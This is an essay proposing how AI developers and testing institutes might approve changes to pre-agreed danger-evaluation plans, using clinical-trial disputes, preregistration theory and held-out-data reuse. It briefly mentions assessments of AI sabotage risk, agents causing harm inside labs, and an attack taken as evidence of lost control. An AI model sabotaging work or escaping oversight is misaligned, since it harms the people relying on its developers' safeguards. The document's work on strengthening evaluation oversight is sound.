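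Some companies have weakened commitments without explaining why. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so, and that Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research no longer included the numerical example of doubling the pace of 2020–2024. They contrast these changes with Anthropic's, which came with extensive public reasoning. Published reasons make a loosening easier to criticise, but Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still propose each change, and its own board approves it.

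### Tighten on notice, loosen slowly

An intermediate rule would keep most of a ratchet's protection while allowing the parties to correct mistakes:

| | Tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The institute gives notice and a reason | Someone independent of the developer approves it |
| Evidence | Whatever the institute already has | New evidence, gathered after the request and not from the model that would benefit |
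| Start | Any test that hasn't begun | After 90 days; models that have already failed must take the test again |

A change that nobody can classify counts as loosening. If a revision tightens some parts of the plan and loosens others, the parties separate the two where they can, so that a developer can't hold back a better test until it gets a higher threshold. The approver should compare each loosening with the original plan as well as the latest version, because small changes could add up to a large one. The rule also has to cover changes to itself, or the developer could shorten the 90 days to one and then request the change it wants.

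The rule lets the parties repair a checker that accepts wrong answers, which they couldn't do if revisions could only make the plan stricter. The approver examines the findings of a blind recheck of all 200 tasks, like the one described earlier, and the correction takes effect after 90 days. The parties can retire saturated tests in the same way, so false alarms need not accumulate. Since the developer can correct a threshold that is too strict, it has less reason to demand a loose one at the start.

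The delay reduces how much a developer gains from an excuse to loosen a threshold. If the developer expects to replace its model in six months, waiting 90 days uses up about half of the time in which a looser threshold would help. The requirement for new evidence prevents the developer from relying only on a flaw it went looking for after a bad score. However, if a safe model failed because of a faulty checker, the developer has to keep unnecessary safeguards in place for those three months. The parties could choose a shorter delay for errors that anyone can verify, but developers would then try to describe every loosening as correcting an error.

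The rule works only if the approver is independent, and it can't stop a developer from interpreting vague wording in its own favor. It also doesn't remove pressure from competitors. A developer could ask for a looser threshold because a competitor has released a similar model without safeguards, and the approver could accept the release as new evidence if it showed that the developer's own safeguards now prevented little harm. If the approver refused, the developer would have to accept the competitive disadvantage of keeping its safeguards or, if the plan was voluntary, withdraw from it.

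## How can a justified change be told from an excuse?

The rule proposed in the last section requires someone independent of the developer to decide whether a request to loosen the plan corrects a mistake or excuses a bad result. Two disputes over drugs show which facts help them decide.

### Remdesivir and the new endpoint

ACTT-1 was a trial of the antiviral remdesivir in 1,062 adults in hospital with Covid-19. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) opened it on 21 February 2020. The original primary endpoint was each patient's condition on day 15, rated on a scale from normal activity to death. NIAID later replaced this with the time a patient took to recover, up to day 29.

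*Are there reasons to doubt remdesivir* (KevinMD, 2020), an opinion piece, accused the researchers of shooting an arrow and then painting a bullseye where it landed. The public dates made this a reasonable suspicion. The trial registry showed the old endpoint until about 20 April, the day after enrolment closed, and on 29 April NIAID announced that the drug worked.

But the registry lagged behind the protocol. Chan-Tack's *Clinical Review*, the FDA's medical assessment of remdesivir, reports that NIAID's statisticians proposed the change on 22 March and that the amendment is dated 1 April. On 22 March the trial had enrolled 72 patients, about 7% of the final number, and the statisticians didn't know who was taking remdesivir or how any patient had fared. The disputed change wasn't the only one to reach the registry late. An earlier amendment was dated 1 March, but *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir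 for the treatment of COVID-19* gives its registry date as 20 March.

The statisticians' reason was that Covid-19 was lasting longer than doctors had expected, so a single check on day 15 could miss a real difference. That would have been a good reason whether or not remdesivir worked.

NIAID also kept the old endpoint as a secondary one and reported both. Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues report in *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* that, on the new endpoint, patients recovered in a median of 10 days on remdesivir and 15 on placebo. On the old endpoint, patients on remdesivir had 1.5 times the odds of being in a better condition on day 15 as those on placebo (95% interval 1.2 to 1.9). Readers who distrust the researchers can therefore ignore the new endpoint and still conclude that the drug helped in this trial. They still have to take the blinding on trust, because a dated amendment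 can't show what the people who wrote it had heard about the results.

Some changes to ACTT-1 came after the interim results. The 29 May version of NIAID's *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020) revises the final analyses and acknowledges that those results were already known. By then, both endpoints had been fixed for almost two months.

A change made for a good outside reason can still inflate the error rate. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, consider a trial that monitors one endpoint and then switches to another. If the trial stops because the first endpoint looks good, and patients who do well on one tend to do well on the other, the second will look good partly by luck. In their simulated example, the new endpoint needs a z-score of 2.09 at the third look instead of 1.96. ACTT-1 avoided this problem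 because it switched endpoints before anyone reviewed its efficacy data.

A fair test also doesn't guarantee that the result will hold elsewhere. Rubin (2020), in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, discusses SOLIDARITY, a larger trial in which 11.0% of patients on remdesivir and 11.2% of the others died in hospital. That trial found no effect on time to discharge either. Rubin, an FDA statistician, still thought the ACTT-1 findings stood, and suspected that the results disagreed because of differences between the trials, such as SOLIDARITY's lack of blinding.

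### Aducanumab and the trial that succeeded

Biogen tested aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, in two nearly identical trials called EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,650 patients. In March 2019 it stopped both for futility, after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* reports that this analysis was planned in advance and pooled the data from both trials. About six months later Biogen announced that the prediction had been wrong and that the high dose had succeeded in EMERGE.

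Biogen kept its planned endpoint, a dementia score from 0 to 18 on which higher is worse. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* gives an average rise of 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose. But *Is Aducanumab for LMICs* points out that in ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

The trial investigators suggested that dosing explained the difference. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that two amendments during the trials allowed more patients to reach the full dose, and that 29% did so in EMERGE compared with 22% in ENGAGE. The amendments are easy to defend because they were made while the trials were still blinded. The dosing explanation is much harder to judge because nobody needed it until the two trials disagreed. If ENGAGE had succeeded instead, somebody would probably have looked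 for a different explanation.

Setting ENGAGE aside makes a large statistical difference, because two trials of a useless drug are about 80 times as likely to produce at least one success as to produce two successes.

The FDA's reviewers disagreed. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space through understanding the aducanumab* quotes the clinical reviewers, who called EMERGE "exceptionally persuasive" on several measures. The statistical reviewers questioned whether it was still a well-controlled trial with a positive result. Outside advisers voted against treating EMERGE alone as strong evidence. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but the agency required a further trial. Biogen ended that trial in 2024, when it gave up the drug.

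| | ACTT-1 | Aducanumab |
|---|---|---|
| Had the people proposing the change seen results? | No, according to the FDA | Yes |
| Would their reason hold whatever the result? | Yes | Doubtful |
| What did the old plan conclude? | The drug helped | Both trials should stop |
| Did new patients confirm the result? | No; a larger trial found no benefit | Biogen ended the trial that might have |

Biogen may have been right about the dosing. A reader just has no way to find out from these two trials.

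### How severe is the test after the change?

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), the psychologist Daniël Lakens proposes a way to weigh deviations from a preregistration, a study plan that researchers file before they collect data. He uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a *severe test*, one that would probably have exposed a claim if the claim were false. A deviation can make a test more or less severe. Lakens doesn't condemn every deviation, because one that makes a test less severe can also make the conclusion more valid. He asks researchers to report each deviation and assess how it affects severity and validity.

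How severe a test is depends on the claim being tested. Kaur discusses a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of such requests would have only about a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful responses on the benchmark, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of a clean result is 59%, so it would be very weak evidence against that rate.

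The hypothetical plan tests the claim that the model would solve fewer than 20% of such cyber tasks, and the model passes if it solves at most 28 of 200. Suppose reviewers who don't know which tasks the model solved find five faulty ones and remove them. The limit becomes 27 of 195, and a model that solves exactly 20% of such tasks on average still passes only about 2% of the time. Now suppose the developer can always find a reason to remove five tasks that its model solved. The same model then passes if it solves up to 32 of the original 200, which happens about 9% of the time. Both changes remove five tasks, and the stated reasons might be identical.

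Lakens describes five situations that can call for a deviation, and all of them could come up in an AI evaluation:

- something unforeseen happens, such as an outage halfway through the run;
- the plan contains an error;
- the plan leaves something out, such as what to do with a reply that stops mid-sentence;
- an assumption fails, for example because tasks that the plan treats as independent turn out to be near-copies;
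- a supporting hypothesis proves false, such as the belief that the answer checker recognises correct solutions.

Another psychologist, Mark Rubin (not the FDA's Rubin), objects that this undermines the reason for preregistering. If researchers may deviate because of what they find in their data, the error rate rises by an unknown amount, so nobody can say how severe the test was. The 9% above can be calculated only because the example fixes the number of removed tasks at five, whereas a real developer might have stopped at two or gone on to ten.

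I think Rubin is right about changes made after seeing the results, unless something like the conditional error principle applies. His objection is much weaker for a blind recheck, where the result can't influence which tasks are removed. The original analysis is also unaffected, so the parties can still report a result with a known error rate.

Another difficulty is that severity and validity have no common unit. An institute that keeps using harness A after a better one appears gets a severe test of the wrong claim. Switching late may improve validity but reduce severity somewhat, and Lakens gives no formula for weighing the two. He also leaves the first assessment of a deviation to the researchers who made it, which is a poor arrangement if one of them is a developer with a model to release.

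### Checks that work whatever the motive

Suppose the new model solves 33 of the 200 tasks and fails the evaluation. The developer then discovers that the solutions to 10 tasks are online, and its model had solved 8 of them. Without those tasks, the score is 25 of 190. The limit for 190 tasks is 27, so the model would pass.

Searching for leaks a week before testing would have avoided the argument, because the result can't influence a choice made before it. When it's too late for that, the approver needs to know whether the reason would hold whatever the result. The developer will say it would, so the approver can check by applying the reason everywhere it should apply. Here that means a blind recheck of all 200 tasks, like the one described earlier, and the same correction to earlier models' scores. If the developer wants only its own failed model rescored, its reason depends on the result.

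The institute should also publish the result under both the old plan and the new one. If both results are passes, as they were for remdesivir, nobody has to settle why the plan was changed. Here the results disagree, so readers can see that the decision depends entirely on 10 tasks. The old result should stand until something else resolves the disagreement. Otherwise, reporting both gives the model two chances to pass, which is a smaller version of the free choice among five runs described in the first section.

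Testing the model on new tasks can resolve the question. If the leak inflated the score and the model's true rate is 13%, the model will pass a test of 200 unseen tasks about 70% of the time. If its true rate is 20% and the developer has only removed some lucky successes, it will pass about 2% of the time. Biogen would have needed years and many more patients for an equivalent test, whereas an institute needs a sealed set of tasks and, at the prices AISI reported, roughly $2,000 of computing.

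The second test gives the developer another chance to pass by luck, so the plan should split the permitted 2.5% between the two tests. That lowers the limit from 28 solved tasks to 27, which seems a small drawback.

A dated log of changes can reveal a pattern that no single change would. Suppose half of a developer's tests go badly, and over several years it proposes nine corrections, all after bad results. If the corrections had nothing to do with the results, the chance of that would be 1 in 512. Even if all nine corrections were right, the log would still be good evidence that the developer looks for faults only when it dislikes the results.

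Besides the date and the reason, each entry should record who proposed the change, what they had seen by then, and the score with and without it. The entry also has to be published promptly. If NIAID had posted its statisticians' proposal on 22 March, five weeks before the results, it would have been much harder to accuse the researchers of changing the plan to fit the results.

### How often can held-out tasks be reused?

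Each score reported on a sealed set of tasks reveals a little about those tasks, even to someone who never sees them. This is a problem with using the same set to check every amendment, even though doing so would be convenient.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt demonstrated this in 2015 for machine-learning competitions. On a test of 200 yes-or-no questions, a competitor can submit 200 sets of random answers, reverse every set that scores below 50%, and then answer each question by majority vote of the sets. The final entry would score about 79% on average, but it would score 50% on new questions because the competitor knows nothing about the subject.

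Their remedy, the *Ladder* mechanism, reveals a new score only when it beats the best reported score by more than a set step, and rounds it to the nearest step. Suppose an institute is testing prompts with a step of 5 points. With the first prompt, the model solves 19% of the tasks, and the Ladder reports 20%. The next two prompts get 22% and 24%, and it still reports 20%. The fourth gets 26%, and it reports 25%. The engineers therefore can't choose prompts for gains of a point or two, which are mostly luck. With steps of 5 points, the reported score can rise at most 20 times, however many prompts they try, so it can't reveal much about the particular tasks.

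Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the best reported score stays close to the true score of the best entry. For $k$ attempts on $n$ tasks, the error is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The error bound depends heavily on the number of tasks but very little on the number of attempts, which appears only inside the logarithm. With 5 attempts on 200 tasks, the formula gives about 33 percentage points, which is too large to be useful when the threshold is 20%. Reducing it to 3 points would take over half a million tasks. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee and ignores constant factors. Real errors are usually much smaller, but an institute can't tell in advance how much smaller.

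Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues published a related technique, the *reusable holdout*, in the same year. It compares the practice-data score of the method being evaluated with its score on the held-out data. If the gap between the two is smaller than a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst gets back only the practice score and so learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If the gap is larger, the analyst gets the held-out score with some noise added. The guarantee requires a large held-out set and lasts until the gap has exceeded the threshold a fixed number of times, after which the analyst needs new data.

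Both guarantees also assume that people learn about the held-out data only through the reported answers. They don't cover a leaked task, an engineer who reads the model's transcripts, or tasks that don't resemble real attacks. For a test of a few hundred tasks, it is simpler to write several batches of tasks, seal them, and open each one once. The number of batches limits how many disputed amendments the parties can settle this way.

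### What AI evaluators put on record

The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues includes a question on whether a developer's report gives "falsification" conditions for its conclusions, meaning results that would have shown them to be wrong, and whether the developer preregistered those conditions. It also covers notable disagreements over how to interpret the results, which could expose an explanation that some of the developer's own staff didn't believe. But STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, and a developer could report clearly that it preregistered nothing.

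*Evaluation Cards* includes preregistration and pre-run protocols in its framework, but not in the cards themselves. The cards draw on published material, and commitments made before a run often leave no published trace, so the project leaves them to separate preregistration systems that a card can link to. Even among published results, which the project's audit grouped by model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the token limit. Without those settings, nobody can rerun the old plan to compare it with the new one. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

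Some researchers now lock their plans with software. The protocol in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* has a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a single character. Whenever someone saves a change to the project, an automatic check recomputes the hash and rejects the change if the result doesn't match the original. The stated aim is to make it impossible to relax the criteria quietly after an inconvenient result.

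A matching hash does not prove that the plan is unchanged, because an author can edit the plan and the recorded hash together. The project's history should show the edit, but someone who controls the whole project can usually rewrite that too. Giving an outsider a copy of the hash on the first day fixes this part of the problem.

A larger problem remains, because a hash can prove that a plan's text hasn't changed but not that its author hadn't already seen results. A developer could test its model privately, write a plan that the model will pass, and lock the plan the same afternoon. It could also lock five plans and later reveal only the one that worked.

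*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026), a study of how well language models write software tests, offers somewhat better evidence. Software enforced the study's frozen plan, and Otterson published the plan for the second experiment before the program that would run it existed. A reader still can't rule out a private early version of the program, but faking results before a public plan would have taken more work. Otterson discloses that an AI assistant drafted the paper from the experimental records.

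The same study shows why a lock shouldn't prevent corrections. In the first experiment, a model from a different company seemed far better at catching the bugs that the first model's tests had missed (p = $9.5\times10^{-66}$). A review of the finished analysis found that a limit on reply length had been cutting off the wordier model's replies unnoticed. After the correction, the first experiment showed no clear difference. The change was made with full knowledge of the results, but it was plainly justified because the fault was visible in the records and fixing it removed the study's most striking finding. Otterson then ran the second experiment with new data, found a smaller advantage for the other company's model, and released a log of deviations.

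The best proof that a plan's authors hadn't seen the results is that no results existed yet. The p-hacking study described earlier met this standard by committing to test a model that wasn't yet available. A testing institute can come close by filing its plan with a third party before the developer gives it access to the model. The developer can't do the same, because it can test its own checkpoints at any time during training. When the developer proposes a change, a fresh batch of tasks is therefore better evidence than a hash.

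## How could developers and testing institutes approve changes together?

While patients are still joining a clinical trial, the sponsor and the doctors do not know how the treatment groups compare, which makes it hard for them to tailor a change to the results. An outside group called a *data monitoring committee* reads the interim results instead and advises the sponsor to continue, stop or make a planned change.

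### Who sees the results of a trial

The FDA's draft of E20 strongly recommends that only two groups see interim results broken down by treatment, the independent statisticians who prepare them and the committee that reviews them. Members of both groups should generally come from outside the sponsor, have no conflicts of interest and play no other part in the trial. The committee sends its advice to designated staff at the sponsor who don't work on the trial. These staff should usually be able to carry out the advice without seeing any results, although the committee may show them the main figures if it advises stopping early.

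People behave differently once they know how a trial is going. Doctors who hear that a drug seems to be failing may enrol fewer patients, or different ones, and statistical analysis cannot correct for that afterwards. The draft recommends hiding the totals from patients, doctors and the sponsor, even in an open-label trial, where patients and doctors know who gets which drug.

A change can also reveal the result that caused it. Suppose a sponsor is testing a blood pressure drug, and readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan sets the final size of each group so that the trial has a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one seen so far. If that effect is $d$ points, each group needs about

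$$n\approx\frac{2100}{d^2}$$

patients. A hospital manager who knows the rule and hears that each group will have 336 patients can work out that $d$ is 2.5.

One remedy in the draft is a coarser rule. If the plan called for 400 patients per group after any interim effect between 2 and 3 points, the manager would learn only that the effect fell in that range. The sponsor can also put the details of the rule in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter, which the trial team can't read, instead of in the protocol. A sponsor that wants some access to interim results has to justify it beforehand and record who saw what.

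### What an institute can hide from a developer

Although an AI developer can test its own model at any time, an institute can still keep some things from it:

| Information | Can the institute hide it? |
|---|---|
| How the model does on the developer's own tests | No |
| The 200 held-out tasks and their solutions | Yes, if the developer can't read the institute's prompts |
| The institute's score before the final report | Yes, under the same condition |
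| Whether a borderline score led to extra testing | Yes, if the institute always runs the same number of tasks |
| The scores of other developers' models | Yes |

The developer could read the institute's test prompts, because the model usually runs on the developer's computers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark that used secure computation and took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers, who wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Where such methods aren't available, the developer can promise not to read the prompts and log who opens them, but the institute has to trust the log.

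A coarse rule would help with the adaptation described in the first section, in which the institute runs another 200 tasks if the score is between 17% and 23%. A developer that counted the requests reaching its servers would learn that the score fell in that range. If the tasks are automated, the institute can run all 400 every time, for about $2,000 more, and include them all in the score.

Because the institute can't blind the developer, it has to blind the people who approve the developer's requests. The approvers should know as little as possible about how the model scored.

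### What existing agreements cover

OpenAI has voluntary agreements with AISI and with the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, on a weekly cycle and with access to non-public tools. Public accounts like this one don't explain who may change a test once the parties have agreed on it.

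METR has published more about its terms with developers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free tokens. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine internal models for a report on the risk that AI agents cause harm inside the companies. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

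In March 2026, METR also assessed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It listed how its two reviews differed and promised a third if the public version contained changes that affected its opinion. An institute could review a revised evaluation plan the same way, but METR was assessing a risk report rather than a plan, and had no power to approve or reject the changes.

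In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

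On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

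OpenAI's terms for METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, come closest to covering a change of plan. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and elicitation experiments as it goes. A second, broader assessment depends on both sides agreeing to its scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for "scoping and iteration" and for resolving disputes. But these assessments examine training, monitoring and alignment tests, and don't determine whether a score on a danger test obliges OpenAI to add safeguards.

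The law covers changes to a developer's safety framework. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, log how and why they changed them, and give the EU's AI Office each new version within five business days. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks yearly and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues explain that without such logs, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment.

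These duties would apply if the developer's framework contained the 20% threshold and the developer raised it. They usually wouldn't apply to a new harness or a new set of 200 tasks, although either can affect whether a model passes as much as a higher threshold does. They also don't let anyone outside the company refuse a change in advance.

### A proposed process

The process below is a proposal. It combines parts of these precedents, and no developer or institute has tried it as a whole.

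A statistician, an evaluation specialist and an expert on the hazard form a panel that decides the difficult requests. None of them helped write the plan, runs the tests, owns shares in the developer or does other business with it. The institute chooses them, and the developer can reject a member only for a conflict of interest. At present, developers choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by Reuters consider a threat to independence. The parties pay the panel from a fund they set up when they sign, so its fee doesn't depend on its decisions.

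An analyst at the institute acts like the independent statisticians in a clinical trial. For each change requested after testing has begun, the analyst calculates the model's result with and without the change, and keeps both figures sealed until the panel has decided on the request.

The UK's classes of modification depend mainly on how much a change matters. These classes also depend on its direction, since loosening a plan should be harder than tightening it:

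| Class | Who proposes | Who approves | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned: an adaptation already in the plan | Either party | Nobody; the institute gives notice | None | It goes ahead |
| Stricter: it can only make passing harder | Either party | The institute, after a second engineer checks it | 2 working days | It goes ahead if the check succeeded |
| Early repair: a corrected fault, or new tasks with a threshold no looser than before | The institute, before it tests the model | The panel | 10 working days | The old plan stands |
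| Looser: everything else | Either party | The panel, on new evidence | 20 working days, then a 90-day wait | The request fails |

The early-repair class is an exception to the 90-day wait. Only the institute can use it, so a developer can't use it to disguise a looser threshold as a correction. If the parties disagree about a change's class, they treat the change as a loosening.

The panel decides by majority and publishes any dissent. If it refuses a change, it must name the evidence that would have changed its decision, and the developer may then resubmit the request once with that evidence.

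Under the proposal, each request would go into a public log, like the one described in the previous section, within five working days. The developer would have to sign a statement of what its staff had seen when they proposed the change, and the log would show if it refused. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are similar. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say so if OpenAI declines to confirm it.

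Such a statement is of little use if staff are afraid to contradict it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed one employee's account and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. An evaluation plan should therefore name topics, including earlier test results, that any employee may discuss with the institute.

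Some log entries would reveal a task or an unrepaired security flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for repairs before they publish. The log can leave out such details temporarily, but it should still show immediately that someone has requested a change.

### Three requests

Suppose the parties sign the plan on 1 March 2027. The institute will receive the model on 7 June and test it from 14 June to 2 July, and the developer hopes to release it on 19 July.

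On 8 March, someone finds the solution to one of the 200 tasks online, and the institute starts writing replacements. By 10 May, 12 solutions (6% of the set) are public, which is enough to retire the set under the conditions suggested earlier. On 17 May, the institute submits 200 new tasks and the results of a bridging run on nine older models. A score of 20% on the old set corresponds to between 18% and 23% on the new one, so the institute proposes a threshold of 18%.

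The developer correctly objects that a safe model is now more likely to fail. A model can now solve at most 25 tasks and still pass, down from 28, so a model with a true rate of 10% on either set would pass about 90% of the time instead of 97%. But a threshold of 20% might be looser than the old one, which this class doesn't allow. The panel approves 18% on 31 May and invites the developer to pay for more bridging runs, which would narrow the range.

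On 8 June, an engineer rehearsing the test on an older model notices that harness A cuts off long command-line output. After the repair, the older model solves 16 of 100 practice tasks instead of 11. The repair only gives the model information it should have had, so it belongs in the stricter class. A second engineer checks the repair on 9 June, the developer doesn't reply by 10 June, and testing starts on time with the repaired version.

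If the harness had instead left solutions where the model could read them, the repair would have lowered scores. The panel would have had until 22 June to approve it, and testing might have started six working days late.

The new model then solves 33 of the 200 tasks and fails. On 5 July, the developer asks to raise the threshold from 18% to 25%, citing a study from May that found that tasks like these are easier than real attacks. The panel knows that the model failed but not by how much. The developer could have cited the study before the test, and its delay is suspicious, but that doesn't make the study wrong.

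The panel therefore asks for new evidence about the tasks. The institute has several older models attack a simulated company network and compares their success there with their scores on the 200 tasks. The panel has until 2 August to decide. If it approves 25%, the new threshold takes effect on 31 October, and from the next day the developer can have the model retested on sealed tasks. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the threshold stays at 18%. Either way, the developer can release the model on 19 July with the safeguards.

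The analyst's sealed figures become public with the decision. They show that a 25% threshold would have raised the limit from 25 solved tasks to 37, so granting the request would have changed this model's result from a fail to a pass.

### Objections

Ten working days is a long time in AI development. Charnock and colleagues note that some outside evaluations last more than 20 business days, but that longer ones can interfere with release schedules. Some institutes have had only a week with a model, which is too little time to wait for the panel. An institute in that position would have to settle all repairs in rehearsal, then allow only planned changes and stricter ones. The 90-day wait delays only a release without safeguards, so it is less of an obstacle than it seems.

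Institutes also have few people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with documents. Software can't yet make up for the missing staff. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, and Mother Jones quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

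Reviewing changes would take only a small part of that scarce time, though. Suppose an institute oversees five plans a year. Each plan has four changes that take an engineer a day each, one early repair that takes each of the three panel members three days, and one request for a looser rule that takes each of them five days. The total is 140 working days, or about two-thirds of one person's year. Writing 200 new tasks would take far longer, but someone has to do that under any procedure.

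A harder problem is that reviewers may defend a plan because they, or people they know, wrote it. Keeping the plan's authors off the panel only partly helps because the field is so small. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It has published corrections to its own time horizons, and in May it concluded that part of a risk report by Anthropic, which gives it access, didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Still, criticising a developer is different from admitting that a colleague's threshold was wrong. The developer's requests should therefore go to the panel without the institute screening them first.

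Commercial ties could bias reviewers in the other direction. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, which also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter.

Finally, the panel's decisions are not binding. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer that dislikes a refusal can release its model anyway. The developer could give the plan some legal force by including it in its published framework, since California can fine a developer for violating its own framework. But the developer could then change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days.

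The institute can publish the log and refuse to call the result a pass. That would at least give customers and prosecutors a dated record to use. In November 2026, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence that the company had lost control.
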